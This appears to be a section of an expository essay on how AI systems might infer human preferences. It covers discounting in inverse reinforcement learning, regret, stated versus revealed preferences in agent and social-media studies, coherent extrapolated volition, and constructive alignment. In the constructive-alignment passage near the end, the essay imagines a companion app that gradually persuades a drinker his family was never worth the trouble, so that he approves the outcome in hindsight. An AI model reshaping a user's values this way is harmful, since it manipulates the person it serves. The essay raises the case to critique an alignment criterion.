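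Even if everyone agreed to treat discounting as a mistake, some uncertainty would remain. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of joining a gym. Before discounting, joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. With the student's discounting, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once someone has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A resolute person joins and exercises anyway, a naive person joins and goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins.

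Skalse and Abate proved that an algorithm may be unable to learn enough about R to work out what a person should do under a different discount rule, even if it is told which of these types the person is and exactly how they discount, and has unlimited data. Suppose a second student gets 2 from studying straight away and nothing later. When the time comes, both this student and ours face 3 from browsing against 2 from studying, so they browse equally often, even allowing for random slips. Without discounting, our student would study for the later gain of 8, but the second would still browse. We could tell these two apart by asking each to commit to a plan ten days ahead. But Skalse and Abate show that, in nearly any fixed set of situations and options, some other reward function would produce the same behaviour but make a different course of action best once the discounting changes. Observing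 people in several different settings might reduce the problem.

We could also assume that people's regrets are true. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If we take this at face value, they want the sword. They could still want the sword, try to lie about it and fail, but if they also keep trying to get swords, that explanation becomes needlessly complicated. Armstrong stresses that such an assumption is "part of the procedure that defines this reward", and doesn't help us discover a reward function that was there all along.

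In the drunk's case, treating regret as true means assuming the Naive Theory without arguing for it. The assumption also fails when regret wins sympathy, as Caplan said it would. Armstrong's milder example is someone thanking a beloved relative who has just given them a present. He suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, although in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions and narratives* he warns that people's answers about themselves are also subject to lies and biases.

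Evidence from inside a person's head could sometimes show what they want when their behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same call either way, but her calculations differ, so anyone who could read them and understood what each part stood for would know what she wanted. Reading the drunk's mind would likewise show whether he was lying, but if he were sincere, it wouldn't help us choose between Yvain's theories.

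### Scoring against choices and against words

Many people now let AI systems act for them, and they can either tell a system what they want or show it through their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods. They asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then made 13 new choices. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 percent of the new choices when it had the earlier choices, 71 percent when it had the written instructions, and 65 percent when it had no information about the person.

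The gap is small and seems to come mostly from how people write their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's earlier choices, accuracy rose to 73 percent. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Participants also couldn't tell which method worked better for them. Leaving out ties, 56 percent chose the more accurate agent to make their decisions, which isn't reliably better than chance.

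In about a quarter of cases, a participant's choices and instructions led to different predictions. Ellis and Huang gave both kinds of information to one agent and recorded which it followed. Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals, though they didn't test this. A user would have no easy way of knowing that the two companies' products handled these conflicts differently.

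Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the participant later chose, which treats behaviour as the truth. If a participant wrote that they wanted to stop gambling on long shots and then gambled on one, an agent that followed the instructions would be marked wrong. The advantage of past choices over instructions was also largest for people whose choices were inconsistent in a well-known way. Such a person might prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of the bigger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller, even though the second pair of options is the first with every chance divided by four. Past choices may reveal this pattern better than instructions do, but a person who noticed it might want to correct it, as Bob did with his sentences. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that true preferences may be unclear when present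 bias or the wish to look good makes what people say differ from what they choose.

Social media companies face that situation. Their ranking algorithms mostly predict what users will click, share or reply to, and so treat engagement as a revealed preference. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's algorithm against users' stated preferences. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

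Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also picked tweets that expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Judged by time spent, the algorithm gave people what they wanted, even though they rated its political tweets worse than unranked ones.

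Different kinds of behaviour can conflict with each other, as well as with what people say. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values and measured the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Posts the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with them, at −0.15, although a replication found a small positive one for Republicans. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies didn't, and X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

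Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. If they are right, the algorithm relies on a wrong assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. It treats an angry reply as a sign that the person wants more, when the person was objecting. Choosing whom to follow is also behaviour, and on this evidence it is a better guide to what people say they value.

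Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each user's tweets by the user's own answers. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This may partly reflect the small pool of about twenty tweets per person. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeds users arranged themselves had about as much politically opposing content as the feed that maximised engagement. Otherwise, the users' feeds differed from that feed more than a random order would have.

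The way researchers ask people what they want also affects the results. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 percent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, 29 percent preferred the baseline feed, and the rest were undecided. When participants specified their wishes through a structured manual method instead, the split was 33 percent to 28, too close to count as a preference. So stated preferences may do poorly only because people had a poor way of stating them. Milli and colleagues regard survey answers as more reflective than clicks, which is plausible, but answering yes, no or indifferent to twenty tweets in a row doesn't require much reflection.

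## Whose wants would an AI extrapolate?

Surveys and clicks record people as they are, including their current mistakes. An AI could instead try to work out what people would want if they had reflected far more than any survey asks them to. Five years before Yvain's essay, Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which described the goal he would give to a superintelligent AI.

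### Fred's diamond and Fred's grudge

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has given him what he chose without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. To find Fred's volition, an AI needs a procedure for working out, from what it knows about his mind and the world, what he would choose if he were better informed.

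Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies such a procedure to everyone. The AI would act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Thinking faster would help, for example, a man who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a much simpler way if he thought about it for another week. "Coherent" means that the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This isn't a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

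More knowledge solves Fred's problem with the boxes, but it may not help Caplan's drunk, who already knows the harm his drinking does. His case depends on the condition about being more the person he wishes he were. Yudkowsky explains this condition with another story, in which Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that killing Steve would not count as helping Fred, and a Naive theorist would agree.

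He then changes the story so that Fred consciously decides to kill Steve, on the grounds that Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, and the rest is rationalisation. Fred also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky again leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, even though Fred consciously chose it. So CEV relies on reflective endorsement, as Yvain's 2011 view does, and not simply on what the conscious mind decides.

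### Which weakness is unwanted?

Yudkowsky later described the goal as what people would want if they knew everything, had considered every option and argument, and had "perfect self-knowledge without unwanted weakness of will". *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger's 2019 survey of AI safety researchers' writing on human values, quotes this description.

The word "unwanted" raises Yvain's question again. In the morning the drunk doesn't want the weakness that takes him to the bar, but at night he wants the whiskey and may resent his scruples. A Naive theorist would tell the AI to remove the craving before extrapolating, while a Cynic might tell it to remove the need to look respectable. Either way, the AI would extrapolate from a man in full control of himself, but he would be sober under the first instruction and drink without apologising under the second.

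CEV decides which desires count towards Fred's volition partly by checking whether Fred wants them to count. But the AI then needs some prior method for telling what Fred wants. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The programmers have to supply a first definition of volition that is good enough, and the AI uses it to find the definition people would prefer. He allows that different first definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. The AI may conclude that the drunk's morning self should decide if the programmers start from what he says in the morning, and the opposite if they start from what he does at night.

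CEV fixes one fault in the test Yvain used in 2009, which asked what he would do with infinite willpower. With willpower alone, the student with the locked Facebook account would stay in and study unnecessarily. CEV also considers what the student would want with more knowledge, and a student who knew the exam would go well anyway would go out.

Yudkowsky also thought that people should be much more cautious than an AI about extrapolating one another. He measured the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard it explained. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. A friend should stop at the short distance, because people are bad at this kind of prediction and too fond of running other people's lives for their own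 good. If Fred hears the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By this rule a friend may help a drunk who says he wants to stop and means it, but should leave alone one who sincerely prefers whiskey, even if years of argument would change his mind.

An AI could go further, but Yudkowsky wanted it to give more weight to a "no" from people's distant future selves than to a "yes". Suppose those future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He soon had doubts about building such rules in from the start, and thought it might be better to leave them to humanity's extrapolated volition.

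### A mind with a hidden master

The wish to be a better person has causes too, and Hanson suspected that people's ideals mostly serve their image. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (December 2009), Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, described an imaginary mind in which something like this is true. Dai offered it as a test for anyone who proposes to extract or extrapolate human preferences.

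In Dai's model, the mind has two parts. The unconscious part, the master, wants health, sex, status and power. It can influence what the person does only by giving the conscious part, the slave, pleasure and pain, or by rewriting what the slave values. The slave controls everything the person says and does. It wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master has made it want, but it doesn't know that the master exists. The slave might love number theory because mathematicians can win status, then one day have a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy.

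Such a person can honestly say that they love mathematics for its own sake. They can also seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons and lose interest in altruism once they have it. Dai asks whose preferences an AI should extract from this mind, and considers three possibilities:

| What the AI extracts | Reason for it | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The values of the whole person | The conscious part is like a subroutine, and its goals are only means to the master's | Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and the conscious part could rebel |
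| The values of the conscious part | It is conscious and in charge from day to day | Its values change, so the result depends on when the AI looks |
| A compromise between the two | It gives both parts a say, as Hanson wanted | He isn't sure he understands why anyone should want this |

The conscious part could rebel by building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the master had time to remove its altruism. The supposed subroutine would then have decided the future. Because the conscious part's values change, the outcome would also depend on when the AI examined them. An AI that examined the number theorist a week before the revelation would fund mathematics forever, while one that came a week later would fund a political career. This element of chance seemed wrong to Dai. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that people fall in love partly by chance and still want the relationship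 on reflection.

Other commenters doubted the psychology. One argued that mathematics is a strange obsession for a status-seeking master to choose, because far more people work hard at it than gain status from it. More likely, evolution gave people a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages. If so, there is no hidden plan behind the love of mathematics for an AI to extract.

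Another commenter asked what would happen if someone told the conscious part about the master and then asked it what to do. Dai replied that he had the same question. Asking the conscious part is the obvious way to apply reflective endorsement here, but its answer would depend on the values the master had most recently installed. Reflection can free the conscious part from that influence only if learning about the influence changes what the conscious part wants.

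Dai says his model "completely ignores akrasia". The conscious part has sole control of action, so a person in the model never takes a drink against their own conscious judgement. The model therefore separates two of the drunk's problems, acting against conscious judgement and having ideals that serve some other purpose. Even a person who always did what they consciously thought best could have the second problem.

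Dai says that Yvain defended, "in the context of akrasia", the view that only the conscious part counts, which fits the essay Yvain had published four months earlier. Direct references like this are rare in writing about AI. Turchin and Denkenberger also list the essay, but they summarise it as arguing that declared preferences are often just "social signaling". That is the Cynic's Theory, which Yvain described in order to reject, so their summary wrongly puts him on Caplan's side. They credit the idea of ignoring unconscious values to one of his later posts, although he had already defended it in this essay.

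### One equilibrium or several

CEV and Yvain's 2011 account both lead to a "reflective equilibrium", but the phrase has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that in John Rawls's method, people start from moral judgements made in suitable conditions and look for general principles that fit them. The fit can be temporary. For example, Bob may be satisfied with his revised prison sentences until somebody asks him to picture the homeless man holding a gun. Yudkowsky's version is the final state a person would reach after considering everything.

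An AI could observe a temporary equilibrium by asking Bob to think it over, but it could only predict a final one, and there may be no single final state to predict. Bob might reach different views depending on which arguments he heard first, or he might keep circling among the same few positions. Some of his judgements might also depend on what other people conclude, just as which side of the road he should drive on depends on which side others choose. This is especially awkward for the moral theory in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which treats "What is right?" as a question about the result of such an extrapolation, because the question would have two answers if Bob had two possible end points.

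The statistician Leonard Savage left a record of reaching an equilibrium himself, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, examine. Savage considered two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- An 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000.

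He preferred the certain money in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second, which broke the rules of his own theory of rational choice. To see the conflict, he imagined a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second. So only tickets 1 to 11 can make a difference, and on those the two choices are identical. One option pays $500,000 on all eleven, and the other pays $2,500,000 on ten and nothing on the remaining one.

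Savage asked himself which he would want if he knew that one of those eleven tickets would be drawn. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he changed his second answer and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency. If he had trusted his second answer more, he could have changed the first and been just as consistent.

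### The man inside the shell

Infante and colleagues criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. For Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue for "nudging" people towards better choices, that means what people would choose with complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, a list that resembles Yudkowsky's. Infante and colleagues argue that these economists picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that they have no evidence that anyone contains such an agent.

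Their test case is a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine giving Joe the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, and they call the result SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he cannot calculate how to weigh health against pleasure, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Following that feeling breaks no rule of good reasoning. If a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and it would be odd to say that Joe had wanted it all along.

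The argument also raises a difficulty for Yvain's 2009 position. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, but the slow kind may not be a rational agent by itself. The automatic processes evolved first, and Infante and colleagues see no obvious reason why the deliberate ones should be able to make decisions on their own. If they can't, an AI that considered only a person's deliberate thinking might find no preference at all on many questions.

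The objection is weaker in the drunk's case than in Joe's. Joe has no complaint about the cafeteria, but a sincere drunk already says which of his two wants he would rather act on. Infante and colleagues deny that every inconsistency has a right answer, but they grant that a model that divides a person into a far-sighted part and a short-sighted part is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. They also accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake.

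Where there is no right answer, they suggest that an economist could still "regularise" a person's choices, which means fitting them to a consistent model because the work requires one. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient might do this with the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey, to get a usable guide without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. An AI could do the same for Joe, as long as it didn't then overrule him by claiming to know his true preference.

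One could also ask what people would do in different circumstances, instead of what perfect reasoners would want. If the wealthy liberal with the SUV really cares about the environment, that should help predict what she would do if her neighbours gave up their cars or if she learned something new about pollution. These predictions are about ordinary people with ordinary limits, so researchers can check some of them, whereas nobody can check what humanity would want with perfect knowledge. The Chennai experiment ran such a check by changing what sobriety was worth to the drivers.

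This approach would expose a drunk who talks about quitting only when he can get sympathy. But Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that even a complete set of such predictions wouldn't separate the person's goals from their mistakes. The predictions still have to be part of a model of human beings that is sensible on other grounds.

### When the AI changes the judge

Another way to avoid guessing is to wait and ask the person later. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build this into a definition of what an AI should do. They argue that people form many of their preferences through what they do and the tools they use, so an AI that someone uses for years will help to form theirs. They represent a person's preferences at time t by θ_t, which includes momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. A trajectory τ is the whole history of the person, the world and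 the AI's actions up to a final time T. The AI meets the condition of reflective endorsement if

D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is with that history, looking back with the preferences they have at the end, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept.

The result depends on when T falls. The drunk may approve of his evening at midnight and regret it at eight the next morning. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention alternatives, such as requiring approval over a longer period.

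A more serious problem is that the AI can affect θ_T. Imagine a companion app that keeps a drinker company every night and gradually persuades him that his family was never worth the trouble. He looks back without regret, so the app passes. It might also pass Kanwal and Tran's condition limiting conflict between a person's layers of preference. They hope an AI will reduce this conflict by bringing everyday choices into line with deeper commitments, but the formula measures only disagreement, and a man who has stopped caring about his family has less of it. Yudkowsky's AI would consult a predicted Fred rather than wait for the real one, so it would not need to change him. But its designers would still decide which experiences the predicted Fred went through.

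Kanwal and Tran respond by limiting the AI's influence. They compare the preferences a person would be expected to have when using the AI with those expected under some baseline, and they cap both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose a man's wish to stop drinking, scored from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.8 if he didn't use an AI app. If the app lowers it by 0.1 a week for five weeks, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. A cap of 1 on the sum would rule out the app.

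But suppose a contented drinker's wish to stop starts at 0.3, and a treatment program raises it by 0.1 a week until it reaches 0.8. The gaps again add up to 1.5, so the same limit rules out the program. A further condition, that an AI must not make people's beliefs less accurate, would rule out an app that lied about the man's liver, but not one that only flattered him.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where helping someone may require changing what they want. For an AI that teaches, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's. For the drinker, a designer could similarly use as the baseline the preferences he would have after seeing a good counsellor. Treatment would then be well within the limit, and leaving him content with his whiskey would count as the deviation. But a designer who chooses that baseline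 has already decided that the wish to stop is the one to protect.
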